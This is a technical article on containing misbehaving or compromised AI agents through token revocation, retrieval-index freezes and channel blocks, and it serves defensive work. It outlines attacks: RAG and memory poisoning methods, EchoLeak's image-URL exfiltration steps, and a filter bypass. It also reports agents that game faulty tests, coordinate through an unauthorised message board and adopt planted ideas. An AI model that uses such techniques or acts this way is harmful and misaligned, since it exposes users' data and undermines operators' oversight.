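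Few Microsoft services support continuous access evaluation. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft resources, and only 33 of the tokens supported it. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys, showed no sign of support. Coverage is growing slowly. Microsoft added Azure DevOps in 2025 and Power Platform in August 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026).

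The software that requests a token decides whether to use the feature, even where the service supports it. An attacker with a stolen refresh token can ask for an ordinary access token, unless Entra ID has tied the refresh token to a particular device. Software that does use the feature may receive a token that lasts up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on the signals to end access sooner. If no signal arrives, the refund agent could make 6,720 calls with a 28-hour token. ERNW found these long lifetimes at only seven of the 33 resources, and administrators can prevent them by setting how often users must sign in.

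Agents often run under their own identity rather than a person's, and coverage for these identities is even more limited. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits support for software accounts to calls to Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to its business services. Developers have to opt in, and the feature doesn't work for managed identities, which are accounts that Azure manages for a program.

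Where token revocation applies, operators can use it to cut off an agent's access quickly. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can mark an app's identity as compromised, and Entra ID then revokes its access without waiting 60 or 90 minutes for the tokens to expire. To keep the app out afterwards, the administrator needs a separate policy that blocks risky identities from signing in.

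### Disabling an agent in Okta

Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, sells a product for controlling AI agents. Its documentation describes a "kill switch", a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the authorization server that issues its tokens. Once all three are disabled, the agent can't obtain new tokens. Tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them separately.

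If an administrator completes only the three steps just after the refund agent receives a 60-minute token, the agent can still make the 240 calls shown in the table. Revoking that token separately helps only if the payment service checks with the issuer or receives a signal from it. Otherwise, the shop has to block the agent at the payment service or hold its calls at the gateway until the token expires.

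The procedure will also stop the shop's other agents as their current tokens run out, if they get those tokens from the same authorization server. Someone has to notice the problem first, because neither a policy violation nor odd behaviour triggers the switch. Okta plans to add automatic triggers, but for now it tells customers who need a quick response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff.

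### Shared and delegated credentials

If the refund agent shares an API key with another agent that checks payments for fraud, revoking the key stops both, and the shop loses its fraud checks during an incident. The shop also can't tell from the payment service's log which agent made a given call. Separate credentials avoid both problems, but the shop has to set them up beforehand.

A similar problem can arise when a single agent has one token for several permissions. If the token permits both looking up payments and issuing refunds, revoking it takes away both. The agent can still answer email, but its answers get worse because it can no longer see whether a customer has paid. With a separate token for each permission, the shop could revoke the one for refunds and still let the agent look up payments.

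Some agents work through an employee's account. In *Beyond Zero* (2026), Valente and Zalewski, who work on security at Alphabet, warn that such an agent may receive all of the employee's permissions, often more than the employee needs. Revoking the account's access then also locks out the employee, who may be the person meant to take over the refunds. Valente and Zalewski propose deciding separately whether to allow each action on each piece of data, with the option to revoke only some of an agent's access. Their paper describes a design and gives no test results.

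Existing products are moving in that direction in smaller steps. Until August 2026, responders using GitHub, the code-hosting service, had to revoke all of a user's credentials together in an emergency. According to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026), they can now revoke a single type, such as personal access tokens, without touching the keys the user needs to upload code.

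Revoking a token can also stop too few agents. The refund agent may start a subagent to handle part of a task. If the refund agent shares its own token, revoking that token stops both agents. But a subagent that obtained its token under a separate grant keeps its access, because OAuth tokens are related only if they come from the same grant, regardless of which agent started the other. The shop therefore needs a record of every grant its agents have made or used.

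Nakash (2026) makes a similar point in *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* about agents that many people have installed. If 40 accounts use the same integration, revoking one grant leaves the other 39 exposed. Nakash, whose company sells security software for agents, recommends revoking the credential first, disabling the whole integration if that isn't enough, and suspending the underlying account only as a last resort. Before making further changes, responders should save the list of permissions, because it shows everything the agent could have reached. They shouldn't delay revocation to do this while data is leaving.

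### Copied keys and exposed signing keys

Revoking a token also disables any copies, because they are identical to the original. The greater danger comes from other secrets that the agent has read. If a customer file contains the password to the shop's courier account, revoking the payment token doesn't stop the agent from using that password. An agent with administrative permissions could also have created a second key for itself. Responders have to look for every credential that the agent could have read or made, as well as those it was supposed to use.

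Responders can revoke an API key or rotate it, which means issuing a new key and deleting the old one. The choice depends on who is misusing the key. If a thief has copied it from an agent that is working properly, rotation shuts out the thief and lets the agent keep issuing refunds. If the agent itself is paying the wrong people, a new key would let it continue. Some harnesses automatically fetch the current key from a central store, so the shop may also have to block the agent's access to that store.

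An exposed signing key is worse, because its holder can sign new tokens in any agent's name, with any permission and an expiry date years away. The issuer has no record of these tokens and so nothing to revoke. A service that checks only signatures will accept them. Introspection catches them only if the issuer looks up each token in its records rather than just checking the signature.

The operators then have to rotate the signing key. They create a new pair of keys, sign new tokens with the new secret key, and withdraw the old public key so that services stop accepting tokens signed with the old secret key. In a planned rotation, they can leave the old public key in place until the last genuine tokens signed with the old secret key expire. If the secret key has been exposed, they have to withdraw the public key immediately, which invalidates genuine tokens as well as forged ones. The shop's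 other agents and its staff may then have to sign in again. Services that keep a local copy of the old public key will continue to accept forged tokens until they fetch the updated list of keys.

Rotating the signing key is necessary when someone may have obtained the key, for instance because an agent had access to the server that stores it. A stolen access token doesn't justify the disruption, since nobody can work out the signing key from a token.

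### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites, to steal data from hundreds of companies. Nothing suggests that the agent misbehaved or that the attackers manipulated it. But the tokens gave Drift access to its customers' other services, as an agent's tokens do. The companies involved had to decide which tokens to revoke before they knew how many the attackers had.

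According to findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had entered the GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts on other services. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export customer records from Salesforce, a service companies use to manage sales and support. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

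On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Revoking the refresh tokens too meant the attackers could not renew their access, but the last known theft had happened two days earlier. In its first notice, Salesloft said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected and asked the others to reconnect, which created new tokens.

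That request looks premature in hindsight. The security company Mandiant later dated the intrusion from March 22 to September 5, so customers were giving new tokens to a system that Salesloft had not yet secured. The published statements include no report that the attackers stole any of the replacement tokens.

The first estimate of the scope was also too small. Salesloft later advised customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys to revoke and replace those keys. It couldn't do this for them because each customer had to delete the key at the service that issued it. On August 28 Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The August 20 revocation had not covered these tokens. Google revoked them, disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace,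 and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, Salesforce had disabled the Drift connection by August 27, and on August 28 it disabled every integration with Salesloft's products as a precaution. These included Salesloft's main sales platform, where investigators had found no malicious activity. Users of that platform could still call and email their contacts, but their records stopped syncing with Salesforce and they lost access to sales forecasts. Salesforce restored all the integrations except Drift on September 7, according to Salesforce Ben. The precaution was disruptive but reasonable, since Mandiant had not yet ruled out that the attackers could move from Drift into the main platform. By September 6, Mandiant had found only limited reconnaissance there.

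Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5. By then it had also rotated its centrally managed client keys, the credentials an application uses to identify itself to a token issuer. Unlike signing keys, client keys can't produce tokens on their own, but changing them invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. Customers still had to revoke their own API keys. Drift's chat service came back on September 16, and Salesloft gradually reconnected other services after that.

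Revoking a token can come too late to prevent data theft, and it doesn't disable other credentials contained in the stolen data. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, reported both problems. On August 17 the attackers exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, so an access token with five minutes left would have been enough. Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens three days later, and Cloudflare learned that it was a victim three days after that. Cloudflare then disabled Drift's account in its Salesforce system, disconnected all other outside services from that system and searched the stolen text for secrets. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which revoking Drift's tokens could not disable. Cloudflare rotated them and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

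## Index freeze: stopping bad content from entering or being retrieved

After the shop revokes the payment token, the refund agent can't pay anyone, but the false policy that misled it is still in the retrieval index. The agent may keep promising 300-day refunds by email, and any other agent that searches the same index may act on the policy with its own token. An index freeze deals with the content itself. The term covers several operations, and the most obvious one, stopping new writes, doesn't prevent agents from retrieving a bad entry that is already in the index.

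### How a document reaches the agent

Looking up documents and adding them to a model's context is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It usually works like this:

1. Software splits each document into passages. A ten-page returns policy might become 20 of them.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
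3. The index stores the vector with the passage's text and, if the shop has arranged it, the source and time of entry.
4. When a customer asks about a late refund, an embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The search software scores every passage against it and returns the closest few.
5. The harness copies those passages into the model's context.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write the score as S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the embedding models for the question Q and the passage T, and Sim is commonly the cosine of the angle between the vectors they produce. The formula doesn't account for whether the passage is true, who wrote it or when. If the search returns five passages, a false one only has to outscore the fifth-best genuine one to reach the agent. A false passage about the return period can enter every conversation on that subject, perhaps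 120 a day at the shop.

Many agents also write and keep their own memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up in which software retrieves relevant memories at the start of each session and saves new ones at the end. Products store these memories in different ways. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed one planted rule through several memory systems. OpenClaw's built-in memory added it to a text file, Mem0 saved it as a database row with a vector of 1,536 numbers, and A-MEM wrote a note with keywords and links to other notes. An operator who froze only the vector database would leave OpenClaw's text file open to new entries.

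### Three operations that people call a freeze

A write freeze blocks additions and changes. Operators can withdraw write permission at the data store or hold new entries in a queue. They have to cover every route in, including staff uploads, automatic feeds from suppliers and the agent's own notes. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests controlling memory writes separately, which would let the shop stop the agent's notes while staff continue to add documents.

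*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes software that queues writes this way. A reviewer sees how a proposed entry would change the current contents, and the entry doesn't appear in searches until the reviewer approves it. The setting is off by default, so the shop would have to turn it on.

Quarantine hides suspect entries from search without deleting them. The search software, not the model, has to enforce this. Not every product lets operators select a single entry. Munirathinam found that the public interface of Cognee, a memory product, doesn't expose the identifier needed to delete one record, so requests to delete individual records had no effect.

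Operators can also switch the agent to an earlier copy of the index, called a rollback. This removes everything added since the copy was made, including good entries and bad ones that nobody has found yet. It also undoes deletions, so if staff removed a former customer's details on Tuesday, restoring Monday's copy brings them back.

| Operation | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Write freeze | New entries and changes, good or bad | Retrieval of bad entries already in the index |
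| Quarantine | Retrieval of the entries operators have identified | Retrieval of bad entries they have missed, and new writes |
| Return to an earlier copy | Retrieval of everything added since the copy | Retrieval of bad entries older than the copy, and new writes |

If the shop only stops writes, the agent will keep applying the 300-day policy. If it only quarantines the policy, a faulty feed that uploads its files every hour will soon add it again. The shop therefore needs to do both, unless it can block the feed.

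### How few bad entries it takes

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that a large index offers little protection against planted texts. The experimenters added five false texts for each target question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions.

Lu and colleagues planted only one document per question and succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. They presented each false answer as an update by acknowledging the old answer, inventing an event that had overturned it, and citing several authorities. At the shop, a similar notice could state that the 30-day limit applied until a recent ruling extended it to 300 days. The tests used small models and indexes of between 115 and 9,139 genuine passages, so the rates may not carry over to a large company's index.

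An attacker may not need permission to add documents. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only asks the agent questions. The questions lead the agent to save misleading reasoning in its memory, and the agent later retrieves that reasoning for another user.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents saved malicious content to memory in 98% of attempts on average, and it later became active in about 60%. Only the agents that rewrote content before storing it ever failed to save it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories moved between 55% and 67% of answers toward the attacker's target. Content that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than content from users.

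Chen and colleagues tested whether malicious content caused a harmful result outside the agent, such as a message sent to the wrong recipient. Across 310 cases and 24 combinations of software and model, the content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the harmful result in 50.3%. Yang and colleagues planted one poisoned tool result in each run and found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though the later effects varied widely. When they tailored the planted text to each memory system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%.

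A stronger model is not a reliable defence. Chen and colleagues tested three models in eight combinations of harness and memory system. In seven of the eight, GPT-5.5 acted on the malicious memories it had stored more often than either of the other models.

All these experiments used content written to mislead, and their rates measure different things, so they don't show how often real indexes return bad content. But an honest mistake can reach an agent by the same route. If a colleague uploads a draft policy by accident, the search scores it the same way it would score an attacker's document.

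### The CoSAI playbooks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework contains three step-by-step procedures for contaminated memory and retrieval that apply here.

In the playbook for MINJA, software checks new memories for duplicates, shifts in meaning and odd chains of reasoning. When it flags an entry, responders suspend access to that part of the memory and isolate the current session. They send security analysts a snapshot of the memory and the questions the attacker seems to have asked. The analysts compare the entry with earlier, genuine ones, then delete or relabel it. They also reset the agent if the attack has affected its planning.

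A second playbook covers Poison-RAG, an attack that changes only an item's tags, the labels that help a search find it. Responders temporarily remove the item from the index, and people check and correct its tags. They then rebuild the index by generating new vectors for the items that passed the check. Otherwise, the search could still use vectors that reflect the false tags.

The remaining playbook covers AgentPoison, an attack in which planted records surface only when a request contains a particular trigger phrase. Responders quarantine the suspect records for people to read, then delete the bad ones and update the index. According to CoSAI, the planted records came up in at least 82% of triggered searches and the full attack succeeded at least 63% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than 1%, so a shop that tested its agent with everyday refund requests would probably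 not notice the attack.

All three playbooks limit the harm by hiding or isolating the content responders have found, and none includes a general write freeze. Hiding or isolating content works for a single planted record, but if the source is still active, new bad entries can arrive while people review the old ones. The playbooks also don't include a search for other entries the agent wrote under the influence of the bad one, although resetting the agent may remove some of these.

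### A contaminated FAQ in a Japanese scenario

The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical call centre whose AI system answers customers from an FAQ database. An attacker hides an instruction in one of the documents, and the system begins telling callers that returns are free. The news spreads on social media, return requests overwhelm the warehouse, and the company suspends the system because nobody can find the cause.

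In the better version of the institute's scenario, monitoring software notices the unnatural edit and switches to a backup FAQ, so callers get correct answers throughout. This rolls back only one data source, which is much less disruptive than rolling back everything the system reads. The institute warns that operators who can't isolate a single file or table may have to shut down the whole system.

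The good outcome depends on catching the edit almost immediately. If the company makes a backup every night and notices the edit two days later, the latest backup will also contain the hidden instruction. Switching to the backup doesn't settle whether the company must honour the free returns it has already promised.

### Saving the contaminated index first

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment and preserving the state of the vector database. Its playbooks follow this order less strictly. In the MINJA playbook, analysts receive the memory snapshot only after responders have isolated the session.

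Recording the details of the false policy first matters most before a deletion or a rollback. Responders need its exact text to search for other copies, its identifier to find the conversations that retrieved it, and its source and time of entry to look for other suspect documents. If they delete the entry first, they may have to guess these details.

If the shop is losing money, it can quarantine the suspect entry before copying the index, because quarantine keeps the entry intact. Before a rollback, the shop should save all of Wednesday's index and its search logs, not just the suspect entry. Only investigators should have access to the copy, and no agent should be able to search it.

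### Rolling back 61 hours

Suppose the shop's index takes in 2,000 documents a day. On Monday at 09:00 a supplier's feed adds the false returns policy, and on Wednesday at 15:00 someone traces the wrong refunds to it. The last clean copy of the index dates from Monday at 02:00.

Going back to that copy discards 61 hours of updates (22 from Monday, 24 from Tuesday and 15 from Wednesday), or about 5,100 documents at 2,000 a day. About 580 of them arrived before the false policy. Spending two minutes checking each document before restoring it would take one person about 170 hours.

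Hourly copies could have saved at most seven of the 61 hours of updates, because the false policy was in the index unnoticed for the other 54. If someone had found it on Monday at 15:00, the shop could have restored the same nightly copy and lost only 13 hours of updates, or about 1,100 documents. The shop also has to keep copies for longer than it takes to notice a problem. The copies from Tuesday and Wednesday both contain the false policy, so if the shop had kept only the latest two, it would have had no clean copy.

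If the index records each entry's source, the shop can instead remove everything that came from the supplier's feed. Say the feed has delivered 150 documents since Monday at 09:00. The shop can quarantine those and keep using the other 4,900 or so, and a person could check all 150 in five hours.

Munirathinam compared seven ways of recovering a memory store that contained 30 planted entries. Each method received a score from zero to one, which was higher if it removed bad entries, kept useful ones and prevented the bad content from coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. Removing entries from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64. Software that looked for suspicious text scored only 0.036, because a plausible false fact contains nothing suspicious. The gap between these two methods is large, but Munirathinam wrote both the benchmark and the software that records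 the sources, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison.

Removing entries by source failed when an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source contained a bad instruction. No automatic method could remove the instruction without destroying the genuine content, so Munirathinam's recovery tool sends such entries to a person. At the shop, someone could create such an entry by using a stolen staff password to add one sentence to the real returns policy.

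The source label also has to come from the software that receives the document, because a misled refund agent could label a customer's claim as staff policy. If the agent summarises the supplier's document in a note, the note should record both the agent and the document it drew on. Otherwise, removing everything from the supplier would leave the summary in place.

A rollback makes more sense when the labels are missing or when an intruder could have changed entries from any source. After restoring Monday's copy, the shop can recover much of the loss by taking the original documents that arrived later, leaving out the suspect ones, and splitting and embedding the rest again. This works only if the shop stores the originals outside the index. Most of the agent's own memories have no original, except perhaps a log of the session that produced them.

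### What survives after the bad entry is gone

Hiding the false policy stops future searches from returning it, but an agent in the middle of a conversation may already have it in its context and can continue to follow it. Cached search results or answers can also keep the old text in use. The shop has to clear these caches and end or restart every conversation that retrieved the policy.

Content derived from a bad entry is harder to remove. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which an agent keeps retrieving the original bad entry, from propagation, in which the agent writes the bad content into new or previously clean entries. They give an example of propagation in A-MEM. Their software excluded retrieved memories from what it saved after each session, to avoid copying old memories. A system without that precaution could spread bad content faster.

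At the shop, the agent might read the false policy and note that a customer qualifies for a refund after nine months. That note is a separate entry, worded differently and with no mention of the policy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such summaries and copies can bring contamination back after a clean-up that seemed to have worked.

To find derived entries, the shop needs a log of the documents each search returned, which CoSAI recommends. From the log it can list the conversations that retrieved the policy, then the notes the agent wrote in or after those conversations, and then the conversations that retrieved those notes. It should keep the agent's memory frozen while it does this. If a conversation containing the false policy is still open, the agent can write a new note from it an hour after the clean-up.

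An agent asked to clean its own memory may leave bad content behind or lose genuine memories. When Chen and colleagues tested this, the bad content was removed in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but it was removed with every required genuine memory intact in only 56.1%. Results varied widely with the harness, even for the same model and memory system. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the clean-up fully succeeded in 93% of cases under the OpenClaw harness but in 24% under Hermes. Operators who edit the store directly can at least check each change against the saved copy.

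Researchers have barely studied recovery as a whole. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agent memory and state and found only 27 with any way to roll back. None of the 27 reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it took. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, also found little evidence on repairing derived content. They point out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, while recovery has to deal with the places where the bad content could become active again.

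### The harm from stale content

A frozen index becomes less accurate as the freeze continues. If the shop has stopped all writes and a manufacturer issues a safety recall for a lamp on Tuesday, the agent may tell a customer on Wednesday that the lamp is fine. After three days, the backlog is 6,000 documents. The shop can reduce the risk by letting a named person approve urgent updates, such as recalls and price changes, while holding everything else.

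A write freeze can also keep entries in the index after they should have expired, since deleting an entry is a write too. *MemSecBench* describes the kind of error this can cause. An agent remembers a supplier's temporary payment instructions but not that they end on June 30, and in July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account.

Freezing memory also makes the agent less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks, though it also makes them easier to poison. During a freeze, a customer who gives the refund agent a new address may have to give it again the next day.

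Quarantine can also make answers stale. When the search software hides the closest passage, it returns the next closest instead. If the shop hides a contaminated returns policy without replacing it, the agent may retrieve and apply a version from three years ago. Whoever quarantines the policy should add a checked replacement at the same time, then rerun the search to see what the agent will read.

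## Channel block: closing what the agent reads from or sends to

A channel block closes a path that an agent reads from, sends to, or uses for exchanges with other agents. Quarantining the false policy leaves these paths open. The supplier's feed can still deliver another false policy, a customer can still email the refund agent new instructions, and the agent can still write to people outside the shop.

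### Closing what comes in

An inbound block keeps new instructions out of the model's context. The shop can block email at the mail server, before it reaches the harness. It can also switch off a connector, the software link through which an agent reads an outside service such as a shared drive, or have the gateway refuse calls that fetch web pages. The block can cover a single sender or website, or everything written by anyone outside the company.

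The mail server can reject a blocked email and notify the sender, delete it silently, or hold it in a quarantine folder. Holding is usually best during an incident, because investigators keep the malicious message and staff can answer the genuine claims by hand. With rejection, customers at least learn that they should phone instead. When a web page is blocked, the fetch fails and the page stays where it was, so there is nothing to hold.

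Operators can block by content or by source. A content filter lets ordinary email through and stops messages that look like planted instructions, but an attacker can reword a message until it passes. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers got past such a filter in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email that read like a normal request to a colleague.

Blocking by source doesn't depend on how a message is worded. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant answer from internal documents by default and read outside content only when the user asks. The assistant then misses some relevant information, which an office worker may accept. The refund agent can't work that way, because its job is to read email from strangers. The shop could instead move claims to a web form that accepts only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. That leaves almost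 no room for planted instructions, but customers can no longer explain what happened or attach a photo.

Attackers can also compromise a trusted source. Dehghantanha lists compromised services among the attackers that an agent's operators should expect. Someone who takes over the courier's email account can send the agent instructions from an address the shop has approved.

### Closing what goes out

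An outbound block stops the agent from disclosing data or causing effects outside the company. The shop can apply it at several points, but none of them catches everything.

| Where the shop applies the block | What it can single out | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | One recipient, one domain, all mail | Anything that leaves by another route |
| Gateway | One tool, certain arguments, a number of calls | Programs that the agent starts itself |
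| Check on typed commands | Commands that match a forbidden pattern | Commands written in an unexpected way, and tool calls |
| Proxy, a relay for web traffic | One domain | Data sent through a permitted domain |
| Firewall around the agent's machine | One network address, all traffic | Requests that some other machine makes |

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company combines most of these controls to confine agents that practise cyberattacks. Its firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to required destinations. A proxy checks each domain, and separate software checks which tools the agent calls, with which arguments and how often. Another program, which the agent cannot switch off, inspects every typed command before it runs.

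Commands that send email, publish code or contact another machine fail immediately. Some other actions, such as installing system software or raising a spending limit, need a person's approval, and the software refuses them if nobody answers. CrowdStrike reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped so far, though it is describing its own product area. It acknowledges that the separate checks on tool calls and typed commands can't cover for each other, and that both miss routes nobody anticipated. The firewall is meant to catch what these checks miss.

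The refund agent has only a few tools, so the gateway is the natural place for a narrow block. It could stop replies that promise a refund and let through replies that ask for an order number. If the agent can run its own code, the shop needs the proxy or the firewall as well.

The gateway can hold an outgoing email as a draft for staff to read, which amounts to proposal-only mode for a single tool. A web request is harder to hold because the software that made it needs a response within seconds, so the proxy refuses it. When CrowdStrike's software refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent looks for a permitted method instead of trying again.

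### Allowlists and blocklists

A blocklist names forbidden destinations and lets everything else through. An allowlist names permitted destinations and refuses everything else.

Suppose investigators find that the refund agent has sent customer records to an unfamiliar website. If the shop uses an allowlist that permits only the payment service, the courier and the model provider, the agent can't reach that site or any other unlisted site, including ones the shop doesn't know about. A blocklist would stop only the sites the shop had already identified. An attacker can register another domain in minutes, and the shop would learn of it only after more records had gone there. An allowlist also works when there is no attacker and a faulty agent is trying one destination after another.

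A blocklist makes sense when operators know the exact destination and a wider block would disrupt a lot of other work. If a typo in one customer's record sends confirmations to the wrong person, blocking that address is enough.

A link to a permitted site may redirect to a forbidden one, so Reddy and Gujral advise following redirects to their end before deciding whether to allow the link. The owner of a domain can also change which machine it points to between the check and the connection. CrowdStrike's proxy prevents this by looking up the machine's address once and connecting only to it.

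The shop can't list every permitted email address in advance because it doesn't know who next week's customers will be. Instead, it can allow the agent to email only the address on the order it is handling. The gateway has to read that address from a record that the agent can't edit. Even then, the rule doesn't restrict what the email contains. An attacker who has bought a lamp has a permitted address, and might persuade the agent to include another customer's details in its reply.

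### EchoLeak: disclosure without a sending tool

Copilot had no tool for sending email when researchers at the company Aim Security developed EchoLeak in January 2025. They showed that it could disclose confidential data anyway. In outline, the attack worked like this:

1. An outsider emailed an employee. The message contained instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
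3. Copilot followed the instructions and placed confidential details inside the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically in order to display the answer. That request carried the details out, without the employee clicking on anything.

The software loaded images only from domains on an allowlist. But one approved Microsoft service could fetch content from other addresses on request, so the data went to that service, which relayed it to the attacker. An allowlist can therefore fail to stop data from reaching an attacker if any service on it can relay data to addresses outside the list.

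Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5.

To stop such an attack, the block has to cover whatever displays the agent's output. Blocking Copilot's outgoing email would not have helped. Reddy and Gujral suggest removing images and unapproved links from answers, and limiting what the display software may load. They worked from published material and didn't test these defences, but a draft can disclose data as soon as someone opens it. If the shop's staff review the refund agent's drafts in a browser, the page should therefore show them as plain text.

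A block also has to be somewhere the agent's traffic passes through. In a related attack called ShadowLeak, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail. A planted email led the agent to visit a web address that contained data from the inbox, and the researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, a firewall at the customer's office couldn't have stopped it, and it might not appear in the customer's network logs. When an agent runs on the provider's computers, the customer has to disconnect the mailbox or rely on the provider's controls.

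### One public surface: Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users of the social network X who tag it in a post. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI released an update that accidentally added old instructions to this function, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler in public replies.

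xAI noticed the replies that morning and disabled the function on X at about 3:13 pm, 16 hours after the update. The restriction seems to have come in stages. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok stopped giving text answers in public first and for a while produced only images, until those stopped too. Users could still talk to Grok in a private tab, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. xAI says the block affected no other service that used its models. The public function returned that Saturday.

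This was an outbound block on one product surface. It was appropriate because xAI traced the problem to the code that prepared posts for Grok, not to the language model, so the private tab and the company's other services could safely keep running. The block came late, though. It prevented new posts, but those already public had to be removed separately.

A similar restriction in January 2026 worked less well. Users had been getting Grok to undress people in photos, and X responded by letting only paying subscribers generate images in public replies. CNN (2026) found that any user could still edit images with a button on X, and that Grok's website and app still generated them for free. The July fault was confined to one surface, but Grok could produce the harmful images in January on several, so blocking public replies mainly changed where people made them.

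### Cutting the links between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) attributes the spread of failures to agents trusting each other's messages by default. Blocking the channels between agents stops a fault in one from reaching the rest.

*INFA-Guard* (2026) represents a group of agents as a graph in which each agent is a point and each channel is an arrow from sender to receiver. In the table A, which records the arrows, A<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if agent *i* receives messages from agent *j* and 0 otherwise. An operator blocks a channel by changing its 1 to a 0. Because each arrow runs one way, the shop can stop the refund agent from writing to the fraud-checking agent and still let it receive the results of fraud checks. If five agents can all write to each other, there are 20 arrows.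 Isolating one agent removes eight of them, four in each direction, and leaves the other four agents fully connected.

Operators can enforce the block in the software that passes messages by having it drop each message or hold it until someone has read it. Holding messages preserves legitimate requests, but the sending agent may time out and resend them, so whoever releases the held messages should remove duplicates.

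It is hard to find every channel an agent can use. OpenAI's agents, for example, coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for running agents on separate tasks. In one, each agent worked in its own container, a partly sealed-off section of a computer, but the containers shared a network by default. The researchers started a small service in one container and read fresh data from it in another. Switching off the second container's network closed this channel, while programs inside that container kept running. The test didn't use a model, so it shows that the channel existed but not that agents would have found it.

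Shared files are channels too. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents on a project and gave one of them an idea to spread, such as saving whales or establishing AI supremacy. That agent could only send direct messages. Agents that adopted the idea wrote it into their memory files, where it survived after the software wiped their context. Blocking direct messages at that point would have left those files in place for agents to read later.

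Operators can also remove some of the links between agents and keep the rest. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, and that agent could reach the others, the ideas spread much less. However, the experimenters had developed the messages for a team in which every agent could reach every other, and messages designed for a chain might spread more. Susceptibility also varied by model. Three of the models tested, including GPT-5.4, resisted the AI supremacy idea completely, while three others adopted it at least some of the time.

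### When the agents have already seen it

A block normally comes after an alert, and by then some agents have read the bad message. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of exposure by giving agents a half-finished harmful task and telling them to continue. Depending on the model, the agents carried out a prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The researchers had generated the harmful work with a model modified for the purpose, so these rates don't show how often agents would be exposed to such work in practice.

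*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies bad conduct that spreads without an attacker. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

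In one experiment, Vaid ran 12 networks of 256 agents. In each round, every agent could see the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

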